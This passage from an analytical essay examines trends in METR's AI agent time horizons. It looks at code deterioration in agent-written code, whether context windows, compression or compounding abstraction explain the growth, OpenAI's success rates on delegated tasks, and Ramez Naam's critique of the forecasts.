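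Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The agents' code scored about twice as high on both measures as code from 473 open-source projects, whose code also deteriorated less often and more slowly. The projects probably differ from the benchmark's small tools in other ways, so comparing trends is more useful than comparing levels.

None of the 15 models passed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, fully passed 14.8% of stages. To fully pass a stage, an agent must also pass all the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make it fail every later stage. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the tests for the new stage, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages.

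Newer models don't always produce better structure. Average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, and average verbosity fell from 0.50 to 0.32. Over three versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.7, erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76 and verbosity from 0.43 to 0.48.

Duplicated code is fairly direct evidence of a missing abstraction, since a shared function could usually replace the copies. The evidence that poor structure caused the failed tests is weaker, because later stages may simply be harder. Researchers could test this by replacing an agent's code halfway through with a well-structured version that passes the same tests, then checking whether the agent does much better on later stages.

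Instructions to write better code made the first version cleaner, but the code then deteriorated about as fast as it did without them. The instructions also raised costs by 12% and lowered correctness by about 2 points. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to improve the compiler's overall design, but did not measure the effect. Having a separate agent restructure the code regularly is more promising, provided that tests confirm the program still works after each change.

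## What the trends imply for forecasts of task length

Agents are still finishing longer tasks, even though their code may be getting harder to extend. Forecasters usually extrapolate the past growth of METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. This works only while the cause of that growth continues, and each hypothesis implies a different cause.

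### The record since March 2025

In March 2025, the best model METR had tested had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. They also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

The first and last figures alone imply slower growth than the fitted trend. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over 20 months. The fitted trend also uses the models in between, so it need not pass through the first and last. The difference may also partly reflect a change of tasks. METR's old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the early and late figures come from different tests, and the same model might score differently on each.

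An earlier change of tasks had already altered the estimated pace. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) used the revised tasks and more models to put the doubling time at about four months across 2024 and 2025, and three months in 2025 alone. The November figure lies between these two estimates. Growth is clearly faster than it was before 2024, but it has not clearly sped up or slowed down since.

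A single new model is weak evidence about the trend. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, up from five for a model released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her 24-hour forecast, though it was measured on different tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range the trend would take about 13 months to cross.

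Errors in the human times affect the estimated doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts, and Fithian notes that an expert supplied 29% of the times because METR had no valid measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

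An error that multiplies every human time by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by about four months. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR's stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, the times for those tasks are too short and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

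### How much text 27 hours of work produces

In an essay written when Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model, Epoch AI estimated that a million tokens hold about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, assuming 250 tokens per image and two images a second. At 500 tokens a second, 27 hours of work would need 48.6 million tokens, about 50 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's million-token window.

Text takes far less room. Epoch AI also supposed that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day at work and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, or another 60,000 tokens, and it rounded the total to 100,000. Twenty-seven hours is three to five working days, so the record would be less than half a million tokens and would fit easily in a million-token window. The way the work is recorded therefore changes the answer by a factor of about 100, and coding agents work mostly with text.

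Neither estimate describes what an agent does, because agents take fewer actions than people but write down far more of their reasoning. A task that takes a person 16 hours can take an agent tens of millions of tokens. That is over a million per human hour, which is closer to the screenshot estimate than to the text one. Agents that finish such tasks can't be holding the whole record in their context windows, so they must be discarding most of it or storing it elsewhere.

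### Whether context windows grew enough

The largest context windows in general use have grown too little to explain the 27-fold growth in horizons over 20 months, if horizons rise in proportion to the window. Gemini 2.5 Pro could already take a million tokens in 2025, and in 2026 the 10-million-token histories in the BEAM benchmark were still more than current models could read directly, so the largest windows have grown less than tenfold. Epoch AI put the growth of context windows at 30 times a year, but that rate does not seem to have continued, since it would have meant almost 300-fold growth over the same 20 months.

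Effective context is harder to rule out. If the best model of March 2025 could use only 37,000 tokens well and today's best could use a million, effective context would have grown 27-fold with no change in the window. Epoch AI reported that leading models were getting much better at using long contexts, and several of the experiments described earlier found older models failing far below their official limits. But those experiments used different tests on different models. To find how fast effective context has grown, researchers would have to give the same test to every model on METR's chart.

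Even if effective context matched the trend, that would not show that one caused the other. Developers improved many things over the same months, and almost any ability that grew tenfold a year would fit equally well. It would be more informative to check whether models with unusually good effective context for their release date also have unusually long horizons.

### If memory is the limit

If an agent can stay coherent only over as much material as it can use at once, and the material a task involves grows in proportion to its length, then task horizons would grow as fast as effective context. In that case, a forecaster should watch context window sizes, memory chips and the price of using them.

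A working year of about 2,000 hours produces 25 million tokens in Epoch AI's text estimate and 3.6 billion in the screenshot estimate. Context windows that started at a million tokens and grew 30-fold a year would reach 25 million in about 11 months and 3.6 billion in about 29 months. With threefold annual growth, they would take about three years and seven and a half years, respectively. These forecasts also assume that the model can use the whole window well.

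Cost could stop this growth well before hardware limits do. In an ordinary transformer, a text 25 times as long needs 25 times as much memory for the stored tokens and about 625 times as many comparisons between them. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind chose not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive. But some employers will pay a great deal. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026.

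The forecast gets worse if every fix might conflict with every other, because doubling a task's length quadruples the number of pairs. If the agent had to hold all the pairs in memory at once, a 30-fold yearly increase in memory would lengthen tasks only about 5.5-fold a year.

The most distinctive prediction of this hypothesis is that task horizons will grow gradually. Memory hardware improves over years, so horizons should jump only when developers release a much larger context window.

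### If compression is the limit

Under this hypothesis, growth in task length depends on training, because an agent that learns to keep the right tenth of its history can work much longer with the same context window. Task length can also jump, because some improvements need no new hardware and can reach every user in a day. For example, rewriting the summary instructions nearly doubled Kimi's score on AppWorld.

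*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the faster growth since 2024 to training by trial and error (reinforcement learning), which developers expanded from a small base. A developer that uses 1% of its computing budget for such training, for example, can expand it 50-fold by raising that share to half. After that, the training can grow only about as fast as the budget, which has historically risen three- to fourfold a year. The article therefore forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 to its earlier rate, a doubling every seven months. By then, two years of faster growth would have left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied.

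November's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet, but a slowdown would show up late in an average over many models. The idea that training is behind the growth has better support. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can reward correct ones. Larger context windows should have helped with all long tasks, including those that software can't check. But the pattern doesn't show whether training improved compression, error rates, knowledge or use of time.

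Longer tasks also slow down research. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by Epoch AI, says that experiments are easy to repeat when a model answers at once and much harder when it takes three hours. If a task takes an agent a week, developers wait at least a week to see how a change in training affected the agent's performance on it. This could slow the growth in task length under any of the hypotheses. The delay would matter less if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, as they did to some extent in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

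### If abstraction compounds

Good abstractions can make the next ones easier to build. An agent with a tested function for rounding amounts can use it to write a function that calculates tax, then use that to write one that produces invoices. If each level took less time to reach than the last, horizons would grow faster than exponentially.

One simple version makes every doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, then n doublings take

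d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. With d at 3.6, the next doublings take 3.2 months, 2.9 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 36 months however many there are. Taken literally, the formula gives infinite horizons by November 2029. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and converts the results to working time at 2,000 hours a year:

| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
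| Doubling every 7 months | 89 hours (2 weeks) | 290 hours (7 weeks) |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours (7 weeks) | 2,700 hours (16 months) |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 390 hours (10 weeks) | 37,000 hours (over 18 years) |

After a year, the last two forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.4, less than the possible error in METR's human times. After two years, they differ by a factor of nearly 14. Both forecasts are consistent with today's data, but they imply very different task lengths in 2028.

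The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, assumed that task length would grow faster than exponentially. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The scenario's curve reached four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 managed only 25 minutes that August. A commenter in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) considered this strong evidence against the model. It is strong evidence against that particular curve, but a version in which the speed-up starts later would have passed the same early check.

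There is little evidence that abstractions compound. Claude Opus 5's robot routines are the best example so far, but libraries of such routines hardly helped models that were already good at the tasks. Human learning suggests the opposite, since each level of a subject seems to take more effort than the last.

Task horizons could also grow faster because AI speeds up AI research, even if individual agents get no better at forming abstractions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if this acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence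 within a year. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The doubling time of METR's horizons has also shortened by a factor of 1.9, from seven months to 3.6 months. Much of the shortening dates from 2024 and 2025, when agents could do little research by themselves, so something other than AI's contribution to research, probably the growth in reinforcement learning, must have caused a large part of it. Doubling times would have to keep falling from here to show that AI's own contribution compounds.

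### Splitting a project into pieces

A reader of the Redwood Research blog suggests that the time horizon for well-specified work will eventually go "vertical", even if no agent learns to stay coherent for longer. In this view, once agents can do tasks of a certain length, a coordinating agent should be able to split a project of any size into pieces of that length. The reader guesses that eight hours might be enough for most tasks.

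METR's time horizon passed eight hours early in 2026 and has kept doubling at roughly the same pace. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because METR excludes work that is trivial to split, and its long tasks are the hardest to split.

Sceptics reply that some work can't be handed over. Alice has spent three months on the invoicing program. If a capable stranger can take over after an hour with her notes, the work divides well and future agents will probably manage it. But Alice may know hundreds of interdependent things, such as which exceptions matter to which customers and why an earlier design failed. Nobody can learn these from the internet, so they all have to go into the agent's context. People absorb such material slowly at first, but can keep adding to it for years.

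How long a project can run when it is split among successive agents depends on how quickly the reading time at each handover grows. Suppose a new agent has to read for one hour for every 100 hours of earlier work, and can work for 27 hours before it loses coherence. Near the end of a 1,000-hour project, it spends 10 hours reading and has 17 left for new work. At 2,700 hours, reading takes up the whole session and the project stops. This limit is 100 times the agent's own horizon, and it grows only as fast as that horizon does. If the reading instead grew by one hour each time the project became ten times longer, the limit would be too remote to matter.

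The dispute is therefore also about compression and abstraction. A project is easy to hand over when its parts are cleanly separated and it has a short, accurate description, but not when its parts all affect each other. Agents may make a project harder to hand over, since their code tends to become more tangled as they extend it. Even when a clean division exists, the agent has to find it before it knows the whole project, so it must decide early what later agents can safely ignore.

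Errors also limit how much agents gain from splitting a project into pieces. If a project has ten pieces and each succeeds half the time, all ten will succeed in about one project in a thousand. Reliable tests would let agents retry the failed pieces, but the GPT-5 agent failed about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon on every attempt. A project cut into ten such pieces would probably contain three or four that the agent could not complete however often it retried. The pieces would have to be much shorter than the 50% horizon, which means more handovers.

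Carlini's C compiler is the best evidence on both sides. The agents began each session with no memory of earlier ones, yet they built far more than any single session could have. However, they needed Carlini to find a way to divide the final large test.

### Success rates on work that people delegated

METR's tasks are self-contained so that newcomers can do them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on work that OpenAI's researchers actually gave to agents. A success is a task that the agent finished without human intervention, and the lengths are estimates of human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last column of the table shows what METR's original curve would predict at the middle of each range for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

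| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Predicted from a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 87% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 79% |

The same kind of curve drawn through OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but it was about 12 times shorter than METR's. A curve through two points is a rough guide, and The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period. Researchers may have learned which tasks to give agents, so some of the growth could come from task selection rather than improvements in the agents.

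Knowledge of the project could explain much of the difference in level. METR times newcomers, so if OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, those estimates would be much shorter for the same work. The factor of 12 is within the range METR found when it compared outside contractors with its own maintainers, which was a factor of 5 to 18. If so, the agents are about as good as METR found, but they start each job without knowing the project.

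Messier goals and weaker checks would also lower success. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it. In interviews, some OpenAI researchers complained about the agents' research judgment, although one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

The kind of task made a bigger difference than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models, which Udinmwen (2026) describes as core software engineering in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Monitoring can go on for days but may not demand much memory, since it requires little more than the latest readings and a few rules. Serving code has many parts that affect one another. The comparison fits the idea that memory demands matter more than duration, but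 monitoring may simply be easier.

METR's newer tests leave the same uncertainty about work without quick feedback. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but according to Newsroom America, METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So judgment is improving, but we can't calculate a doubling time from verbal grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

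### Naam's critique and the objections to it

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the new data discredit the usual forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two sets of horizons at 80% success. One set comes from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam derives the other by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into the horizons that METR's trend would imply. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

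The figure for OpenAI is plausible. A rough curve fitted to its delegated tasks gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes in October, up from 13 in March, although both are extrapolations from tasks of two hours or more. The 80% horizon hardly moved while the 50% horizon more than doubled, which agrees with Naam's claim that reliability on real work has grown far more slowly than forecasts implied. METR's 80% horizons may also have lagged for a time. Readers of *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* noticed that Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had been a surprise, was on an ordinary straight line at 80%. However, METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar.

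One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the index may be the wrong measure, and METR's results give this some support. Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation for 80% success, whereas METR's figure of up to 27 hours is for 50%. In METR's original data, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. At that ratio, the current 80% horizon would be around 5.4 hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times. The larger ratio is a good argument against converting index scores into horizons beyond the range METR has measured, but it is weaker evidence about METR's measurements.

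Even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which would make its internal data unrepresentative, that lead can't explain a 33-fold gap between two estimates for the same models. A lead could affect the frontier comparison, but six months would account for a factor of only about three at METR's growth rate. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

Impossible tasks are the most serious objection to a comparison at 80% success. METR mostly uses tasks that someone has completed, but a researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible for anyone, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. On METR's original curve, impossible tasks at that rate would cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length and the 50% horizon to about two-thirds. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible,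 even an agent that completed every possible task would have no 80% horizon.

Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of Naam's gap and much of the slow growth at 80%. They explain little of the twelvefold gap at 50%, which the agents' lack of project knowledge may explain better. OpenAI could test this by giving a sample of the tasks its agents failed to researchers who know the code and to newcomers. If the newcomers needed days for what the researchers did in three hours, the two sets of data would largely agree. If neither group could finish, that would suggest the tasks were impossible.
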